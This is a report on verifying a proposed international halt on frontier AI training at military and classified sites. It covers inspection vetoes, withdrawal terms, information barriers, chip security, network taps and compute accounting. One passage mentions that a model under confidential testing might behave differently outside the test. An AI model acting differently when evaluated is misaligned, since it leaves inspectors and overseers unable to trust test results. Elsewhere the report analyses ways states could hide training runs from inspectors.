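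The concession also covers only how a site uses its chips. Article IV, which covers the approval of training runs, makes no similar concession for sensitive sites. If the Pentagon wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a Chinese inspector would have to be in the building and sign the approval. The director-general could authorise exceptions for activities that seemed safe, but China could veto them. A military could therefore run existing models while automatic instruments monitored the site, but larger training runs would require inspectors from its main rival to be present.

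Mobile military computers would also be a problem. A warship carrying three servers with eight H100s each to run a finished model would exceed the limit for unmonitored clusters. The draft doesn't explain how a ship could serve as a declared facility, and a navy would be very unlikely to agree to report its position or carry foreign inspectors. Negotiators would need a separate rule for such equipment, perhaps one that restricted the connections between chips so that the chips could run models but not train large ones.

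The commentary says that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to "surveil and disable if necessary". A register of military clusters would invite Iran's objection that inspections help an enemy choose targets, especially since Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes on prohibited projects as a last resort.

### Who would see the secrets

The draft includes rules for inspecting classified training data. Technical staff could examine it only under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and the inspectors approving the run could not take data or storage devices away. These rules would prevent someone from leaving with a copy of an intelligence agency's files, but that person could still remember an agent's name.

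The model itself has less protection. At the technical body's request, a country would have to hand over the finished model and copies saved during the run. One article bars other countries from gaining access to the model without its owner's permission, but another requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The draft doesn't specify which rule applies to weights. If the second did, the United States and China could receive an Indian military model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP.

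Under the draft agreement, declarations, monitoring data and inspection results would clearly all go to both governments. Scher and colleagues expect each government to insist on reaching its own conclusions about the other, and sharing this information would give each the evidence to do so. But it would also sacrifice one of the main advantages of an international body, which could have kept each country's secrets from its rivals.

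### Could the United States or China block an inspection of itself?

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A challenge inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consensus, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. If China asked to search a hangar on an American air base, the United States could block the search.

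Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the chemical weapons procedure but made them stricter in some ways. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials can search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. However, a large cluster can do a lot of training in 24 hours. A run that had already been going for 33 hours on 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP before the inspectors got in.

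The draft's voting rule is much weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which neither accuser nor accused votes and an inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it. On a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote when one member accused the other, so every request would go ahead. That might be acceptable, because the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrain a government that wanted to use them for spying. But the United States and China would each have to give up the veto they have under the present text.

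An accused country could also obstruct the choice of inspectors, since both it and the accuser must approve them. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid delay, but these would help only if enough of the people listed were available when a dispute began.

Countries outside the council would have no veto. If the United States and China agreed to search a site in India, India could reject particular inspectors but would have to open the site. If India suspected an American site, it would need American consent to have it inspected. Adding other powers to the council would make it more representative, but each new member could also veto inspections of itself and its allies.

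The draft also leaves a gap for bases abroad. It requires the country "in which the site is present" to provide access. For an American base in Germany, that country is Germany, which may not have the right to open a classified American building. The chemical weapons rules avoid this problem by covering any place under a member's jurisdiction or control.

The veto applies only to suspected sites. At a declared facility, inspectors would already be present, and the United States and China could each forbid the other's training runs above 10²² FLOP. The agreement would therefore give each country far more power over its rival's reported chips than over any hidden ones.

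A member that blocked an inspection could also block the council's decision on whether it had broken the agreement. But any country with credible evidence of a prohibited project could act alone, first with sanctions and, if those failed, with sabotage or a military strike. The council would review the action afterwards, and a member that had carried it out could block the council from condemning it. Scher and colleagues consider the threat of such action essential to making the agreement work.

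Treating a vetoed search as proof of cheating is a dangerous substitute for inspection. A host might veto a search to protect an aircraft or a code-breaking centre, and its rival might conclude that the host is hiding a training cluster, much as American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors. The rival could then attack a nuclear power over a suspicion that inspectors might have quickly dispelled.

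### Two earlier drafts

MIRI's first version would have made an inspection much harder to block. It appeared in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under *Article III* on the book's website, an international agency would have carried out the checks, overseen by a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats but no veto. A majority could have approved a challenge inspection, so if all 15 countries took part, eight could have sent inspectors to an American base.

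The September draft set the same limits on training, but its *Article IV* would have had the agency approve training runs. A run could begin if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency would have kept information about a declared run to itself unless it found a violation. The September version of *Article VII* already adjusted checks to a site's national security sensitivity, but included nothing about giving foreign inspectors less access. The September *Article IX* would have placed the agency's auditors in organisations that might do banned research, whereas in the November version the auditors come from the United States and China.

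Scher and colleagues say the newer structure is meant to give each power the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. It probably suits Washington better, since the United States has rejected international control of AI, but it exposes each country's secrets directly to a rival. It is also unusual for the accuser to carry out a challenge inspection. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that challenge inspections were concentrated in treaties that leave inspection to an international inspectorate.

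An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), would explicitly ban "civilian or military" development above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's wording also covers the military but doesn't use the word, and a government seeking an exemption could point to that omission. Since negotiators know that most existing AI rules exclude defence, adding "military" would prevent an argument with almost no downside.

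Miotti would also ban the possession and use of models above the limit. The Pentagon would then have to switch off the most capable commercial models on its classified networks, because they almost certainly took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's November draft would let it keep them, which makes that draft easier for a military to accept.

| | Miotti's treaty, 2023 | MIRI draft, September 2025 | MIRI draft, November 2025 |
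|---|---|---|---|
| **Military training** | Named in the ban | Covered as the state's own training | Covered as the state's own training |
| **Who inspects** | An agency to be negotiated | An international agency | The US and China, with a technical body |
| **Who approves a challenge inspection** | Not settled | A majority of the council | The US and China together |
| **Who sees reports on training runs** | Not settled | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the US and China |

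The 2023 treaty contains few provisions on inspection. Countries would report where they kept large numbers of advanced chips and promise to negotiate rules for independent investigators. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto a response against itself. Of the three texts, only the September draft would let other countries order an inspection of the United States or China against its will, which may also make it the one they are least likely to sign.

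### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and verification could leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think AI developers are not on course to work out how to control superintelligence before they build it. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the agreement.

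A government that accepted that estimate might admit Chinese inspectors to a weapons laboratory, but one that put the risk at one in 10,000 would think the agreement gave away its technological lead and exposed its secrets for very little in return. The American insistence on staying ahead suggests that Washington is much closer to the second view. When Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

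MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, replies that this is often true of a policy until it suddenly isn't. A near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the dangers could change governments' minds. That possibility is a reason to have a draft ready, but it isn't evidence that anyone will sign it.

MIRI also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other about major training runs. They would test verification methods together before agreeing to limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles an early step. In a later step, each country would confidentially tell the other every year what its most important AI systems could do, what hardware they used and where its data centres were. Neither government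 has publicly offered to do this, and military systems would be the hardest to include.

Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by concentrating chips in a few places and putting researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but argue that the present course is worse because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. Both would be hard to apply to intelligence agencies, which would do much of the searching for hidden chips and already work largely in secret.

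Some critics think the plan is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that openly broke the agreement could use them at once. If everyone had destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to prevent a breakout. Military clusters are the hardest case for this choice, because the military would control them and is the organisation best able to expel inspectors and defend the building.

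### How the agreement would end

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving control problems and broadly agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong safeguards against misuse and a global AI project under international monitoring. The halt could last for decades. Critics who prefer slower, supervised development object that a longer halt would give governments more chances to abandon it, and that safety researchers learn more from studying more capable models. The draft allows exceptions for safety work, though the United States or China could veto them.

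A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to disable its covered clusters and chip-making equipment or transfer them to council-approved control. It could still face attack afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. The article makes no exception for military computers, so, read strictly, it would require a departing United States to disable or hand over the machines that simulate its nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but no military would want to depend on a computer that its rival could turn off during a war.

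*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes much easier terms. The agreement would last five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on training compute. The conditions would cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

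Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a frontier data centre can be built, and estimates that the fastest builder needed about four months. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that would end once a specific goal was achieved. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave. Finke values this freedom because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat, and in the scenario Finke considers, little besides concern for its reputation would deter it. By this argument, MIRI's exit terms could backfire, because a military that expected to lose its computers if it left openly would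 have a reason to hide some from the start.

Military secrecy would complicate several of the conditions that Finke considers for raising the limit. One is a period without serious AI incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A government that wanted to end the limits could conceal an accident in a classified programme. A panel of experts also could not judge whether AI was safe to develop further without knowing what military laboratories had already built.

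A fixed term might make inspections easier for a military to accept, as the thirteen-year limit did at Votkinsk. But Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the final years preparing to train again. They would still have their chips under Finke's terms, and a country with 100,000 H100s in declared facilities could pass 10²⁴ FLOP less than six hours after the agreement ended. Each government would therefore have to decide well before then whether it trusted the other's plans.

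## Checking classified computing without reading its contents

MIRI's draft would let military sites rely more on instruments and less on foreign visitors. That works only if instruments can check secret work without revealing it. American and Russian nuclear scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s. They eventually built a machine that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show an inspector only red and green lights.

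### The Trilateral Initiative

The machine grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their arsenals needed, and they wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that material removed from their weapons programmes stayed out. Inspections under the existing voluntary offers could not confirm this. The United States had opened 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium to inspection in 1993, but it could have taken them back at any time, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project.

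Much of the material was still in the form of weapon parts, and the IAEA's usual instruments would have revealed secrets about their design. The project's experts looked for an instrument that could not pick up secrets and found none. They decided to put an information barrier around the usual instruments, so that the inspector would see only the answers to questions both sides had agreed on beforehand.

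*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes three checks on a container: whether it holds plutonium, whether it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does, and whether the plutonium's mass is above an agreed threshold. A gamma-ray detector performs the first two checks, because each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. To find the mass, a second detector counts neutrons that arrive in bursts when nuclei split, and a computer combines this count with the isotope ratio.

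If the threshold is 2 kilograms, a container with 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium produces three green lights, and one with 1 kilogram produces two green lights and a red one. The inspector doesn't learn the exact mass in either case. This protection depends on keeping the threshold fixed. If inspectors could reset it for every measurement, they could halve the range of possible masses each time, and ten measurements would narrow a 4-kilogram range to about 4 grams.

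The parties also chose to confirm only that each item contained weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold. They had considered confirming that it was a warhead or a particular warhead part, but that would have exposed more secrets. An AI inspectorate would have a similar choice between checking the size of a training run and checking what the model can do.

### Why both sides had to trust the machine

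The host had to be sure that the machine would not leak secrets, and the inspector had to be sure that the host had not rigged it to show green whatever was inside. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Displaying detailed readings would have made authentication easy, but it would also have revealed the secrets.

The designers shielded the machine against radio and other signals to prevent leaks. Its computers had no hard drives and kept secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. A separate circuit cut the power if anyone opened the machine during a secret measurement.

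To help the inspector, the machine, called AVNG for short, also had an open mode in which it measured plutonium that wasn't secret and displayed everything. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the computer taking the measurements received no signal about which mode was on. It therefore could not switch from working properly in tests to working differently on secret items.

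Secrecy also made the machine harder to repair. Two early American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see the readings that would have explained them. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host private access to error codes, through a barrier that would stop the host from tampering with the machine.

It was also unclear who should supply the equipment. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, if the IAEA supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it using methods they would not disclose, and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to check that they had not altered it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together.

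They never used it for inspections. By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost agreed on a model legal text, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and the parties declared the project complete in 2002. American and Russian laboratories continued the technical work, and in June 2009 the Russians demonstrated a finished machine at their nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov.

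Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the American observers had to stay outside the secure area. They followed events by telephone and watched videos in the afternoons. To check that the videos were genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also chose one of the containers for measurement. The lights were correct every time, and the machine shut itself down when someone opened a door during a secure measurement.

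This was a more convincing use of cameras than the one at Parchin, because the observers could test both the video and the instrument. But the operators measured plutonium made for testing, not real weapon parts. Thron and colleagues accept that such checks generally can't give absolute confidence, and the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the instrument itself.

An AI inspectorate could not simply copy the design used at Sarov, since much of the evidence about a training run is in files that the host created. A country under a limit on AI training would also have to show that something had not happened on any of thousands of chips over many months, whereas the host at Sarov had to show that something was present in one container.

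### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared jobs took place as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A careful cheater would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors' chances of catching a violation were 95, 90, 80 and 20 percent across the four tasks, their chance of catching that cheater would be only about 20 percent.

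The study, led by researchers at RAND, a US research institute, describes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on network links, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks, so one could compensate if another failed. The layers are meant for work on thousands of chips over several months, so they would not cover a ministry's short fine-tuning job.

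**Records signed by the chip.** Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a key locked inside the chip, so inspectors could later confirm which code and data produced a model. A limited version exists as open-source software. Baker and colleagues outline a complete version, in which the host could not delete a record or avoid creating one.

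A related feature, confidential computing, comes closest to the plutonium machine. The host supplies an encrypted model and the inspectors supply encrypted test questions. A program that both sides have read runs the test and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique in safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But a company that volunteers for a pilot has little reason to attack the chip, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount.

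Chip security has a poor record even against people with few resources. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust records from chips that American companies had designed.

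**Taps on network links.** Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, since both sides can vet them and attach them to chips already in use. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers. Inspectors or a computer they trust then compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced.

Tapping every link would require engineers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips, and the host would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. In a classified cluster, the traffic could include parts of the model, so the tap would need an information barrier of its own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that captures traffic for later checks. The gateway would provide raw evidence of how a cluster had used its chips, but someone would still have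 to judge whether that use was allowed.

A cruder method is to make the links too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it especially promising and give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. If the outside link carried 100 megabits a second, it could easily send text to thousands of users. But exchanging corrections just once for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about four and a half hours, and a large training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

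Inspectors could check and seal these links without seeing any code, which should appeal to a military, but the military would have to accept that it could not quickly switch the chips to a large training run in a crisis. The method would also not stop small jobs such as the fine-tuning in earlier examples, which the 128 chips could finish in under three hours at half their peak rate. Scher and Thiergart expect better techniques for training across distant sites to cause problems too, since chips that exchange less data can work over slower links.

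Sensors can measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) tests whether the current flowing into a chip matches the declared work. It uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including some training within jobs declared as inference. Such recordings can show whether there is a usable signal, but not whether a government could defeat the method at a working data centre.

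Sensors can measure how hard the chips worked, but not whether the host described the job truthfully. To check the description, inspectors could repeat random samples of the job. Suppose the host divides a 30-day run on 10,000 chips into 1,000 segments and saves the model's weights at the start and end of each. If the records for 5 percent of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 60 segments have a more than 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. They would need about 600 chips for a month, which would cost $18 million to buy at $30,000 each. They would also need a way to detect records designed to pass this check, which is still a research problem.

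The inspectors would repeat the segments in a jointly trusted facility. They would supply and secure the computers, while the host controlled the building's connections and searched people for storage devices as they left. The arrangement resembles the plutonium machine, but at the scale of a building. To repeat a job that used secret reports, however, an intelligence agency would have to load those reports onto computers supplied by a rival and trust the building's security to prevent a leak.

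Staff could report violations, and many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for a version of Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. These chances would not really be independent, since fear of punishment affects everyone. A classified programme would also choose its staff for their loyalty and tell many of them little about the whole project. AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

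Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, and having them meet inspectors regularly so that a government can't easily keep them quiet. Interviews could also catch people who try to lie but give inconsistent accounts. Inspectors could ask only a short list of agreed questions, and the study suggests that citizens of third countries conduct the interviews. Even so, an intelligence agency would have to arrange regular meetings between its own officers and foreign officials, which it normally tries to prevent.

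A government can use its own intelligence services to look for violations without the host country's permission. But few countries have strong ones, and a government that discovers a violation may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source.

By late 2026 the six layers were at very different stages.

| Layer | Already exists | Tested for checking AI | Still only a design |
|---|---|---|---|
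| **Chip security features** | Secure boot and confidential computing in commercial chips | A pilot of confidential safety tests | Complete records that a hostile state could not forge |
| **Network taps** | Ordinary taps for computer networks | No large public trial known | Taps that both rivals trust, covering a whole AI cluster |
| **Sensors and repeated samples** | Power meters, and research methods for repeating parts of a run | Readings from H200 chips | Accounting for a whole cluster, and a jointly trusted facility |
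| **Whistleblower programmes** | National programmes for other laws | No treaty programme for AI | Protected contact between military staff and foreign inspectors |
| **Interviews** | Interviews in other kinds of inspection | No treaty programme for AI | Agreed questions for classified AI projects |
| **National intelligence** | In use | Results are mostly secret | Ways to share evidence without exposing sources |

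### Accounting for a month of computing

Sensors, declarations and repeated samples come together in compute accounting. As in the earlier comparison with nuclear material, inspectors look for computing that the declared jobs don't explain. Suppose a military declares 10,000 H100s that run for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, at half their peak rate:

**10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

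If the inspectors can account for 95 percent of this computing, about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP remains unexplained. That gap is not suspicious in itself, because hardware fails, jobs crash and restart, and meters are imperfect even at an honest site. But it equals the output of 500 unmonitored chips, and over several months it could hide a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training.

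| Unexplained share | Computing it could hide in 30 days | What that would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP | A run at MIRI's ban level in 47 days |
| 1 percent | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | The same run in about 234 days |
| 0.1 percent | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | A run above MIRI's approval level within the month |
| 0.005 percent | 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Fine-tuning a 100-billion-weight model on a billion tokens |

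The Trilateral Initiative's working group discussed a similar question about plutonium. It never formally adopted a standard, but it assumed that a country withdrawing about 1 percent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. A 1 percent margin would be less reassuring for this cluster because it could still hide enough computing for a banned training run within a year. The same percentage would also hide more computing in a larger cluster. With 100,000 chips, a 5 percent gap could hide 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1.

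Much of the uncertainty would come from how efficiently the job ran, which a power meter alone can't measure. Suppose the host declares a job of 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak rate, the job fills the 30 days, but at 50 percent it takes 24. If inspectors can't tell which rate is realistic, they can't account for the other six days, in which the cluster could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

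To narrow this down, inspectors would need to know the model's size and design and how the host had divided the work among its chips. They might not need the secret data, because the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on what the text is about. They could time part of the job using meaningless text instead. But they would still learn how large the model was and how skilfully the host used its hardware. The test would show only how long the declared job should take, so they would need other evidence that the host had run it.

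Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error might require a sensor on every chip, whereas one per server rack would be enough if inspectors accepted larger margins. Readings that detailed could show when each experiment began, how often it failed and when the programme was busiest. Closing the smallest gap in the table, about two minutes of the whole cluster's work in a month, would require an almost complete log of every chip's activity. For a classified site, that log may be as sensitive as the model.

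An information barrier could do the subtraction in private and show a green light when the gap was below 5 percent. A red light would be harder to interpret. At Sarov, a red light for mass meant only that the container held less than the threshold. At a data centre, it could mean a secret training run or a week of broken cooling pumps, and the host would have to reveal more to show which. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and ask for a temporary shutdown only if doubts remain. A military that accepted this system would have to decide beforehand how much secret information it would reveal after a false alarm.

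### What the checks could establish

**Was there a large training run?** This is the question the tools are best suited to answer at a declared site. Meters could limit how much computing was possible, slow links could keep groups of chips from training together, and repeated samples could expose a false description. But a total of 10²⁵ FLOP would not by itself show whether the cluster had been training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish the two at a site run by a determined government, but they think temporary access to the code would help.

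No sensor can measure what a model was trained to do. Help Net Security points out that nothing in a model's weights or code shows from outside whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order not to launch a weapon. Methods for understanding how a model works internally are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments. Inspectors could use confidential computing to have a model answer test questions, but it might behave differently outside the test. They would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the military used, and a short fine-tuning job the next day could change it.

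The answers to inspectors' questions could be secret. If inspectors asked whether a model could find weaknesses in a particular kind of air defence system, a rival would learn a great deal from a yes. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might restrict the data used to train military models, such as data about weapons, because inspectors could check data more directly than a model's purpose. They add that small models, which their methods don't cover, may be good enough for many narrow military tasks.

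Devices attached to declared chips can't detect undeclared sites, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves that problem outside its scope. This is the weak point of the approach, because a country with a hidden cluster could pass every check at its declared ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to find secret buildings. Inspectors would regularly check whether a random sample of chips was still at the recorded locations.

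Small errors in chip records would also matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. If the records missed 0.25% of them, about 10,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before tracking began. The remaining evidence about military sites would come mostly from intelligence services and informants, and neither can show that a country has no hidden cluster.

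### Can access make up for missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often replace technology. For example, a chip that could prove its own location would be useful, but inspectors could visit a data centre now, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, provided the governments had the political will and gave inspectors access.

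*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable", though it notes that they need a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level combines short-notice visits, taking sample chips apart and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale say that nobody can do this yet, so inspections that might work against a determined military are still unavailable.

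Harack and colleagues, by contrast, expect militaries and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work and think future treaties may have to cover that work, so they look for verification methods compatible with secrecy. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here, because when an instrument is missing, the access inspectors need instead may reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect.

At a classified site, managed access would let inspectors count chips, as in the air base example. They could also seal slow links or confirm that a machine was off. To find out what a running cluster was doing, they would need access to code and logs, which a military would be least willing to give. Inspectors could therefore probably verify where the chips are and how they are connected, as the optimists argue, but probably not what the chips are computing, as the sceptics argue.

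Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor could examine a model and devise new tests as it went. Both sides could then erase the auditor's memory, which they couldn't do with a human inspector. But the two governments would have to trust the auditor as much as the Americans and Russians had to trust the plutonium machine, and the auditor would be far more complicated to check.

Putting large training runs in separate buildings would also help. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. A military could then run the finished models on classified networks with slow links between groups of chips, but it would still have to declare its large training runs.

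Experts disagree about how soon better instruments could replace access. Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort in their hopeful forecast for verifying rules on data centres, and they judge that nobody could verify such rules today. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much less agreement about mechanisms built into hardware. The most optimistic experts thought tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to begin production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one tamper-resistant device for existing chips could probably be ready for use in less than two years. The gateway design published in June 2026 was still schematic.

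Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on such devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a wider group of hardware methods announced in 2025. Mayhew describes how governments can decline to pay for the technical work because no agreement is in sight, and then have nothing ready when they want one. Even with the support of two nuclear powers' weapons laboratories, the plutonium machine took 13 years from the start of the Trilateral Initiative to the demonstration at Sarov.
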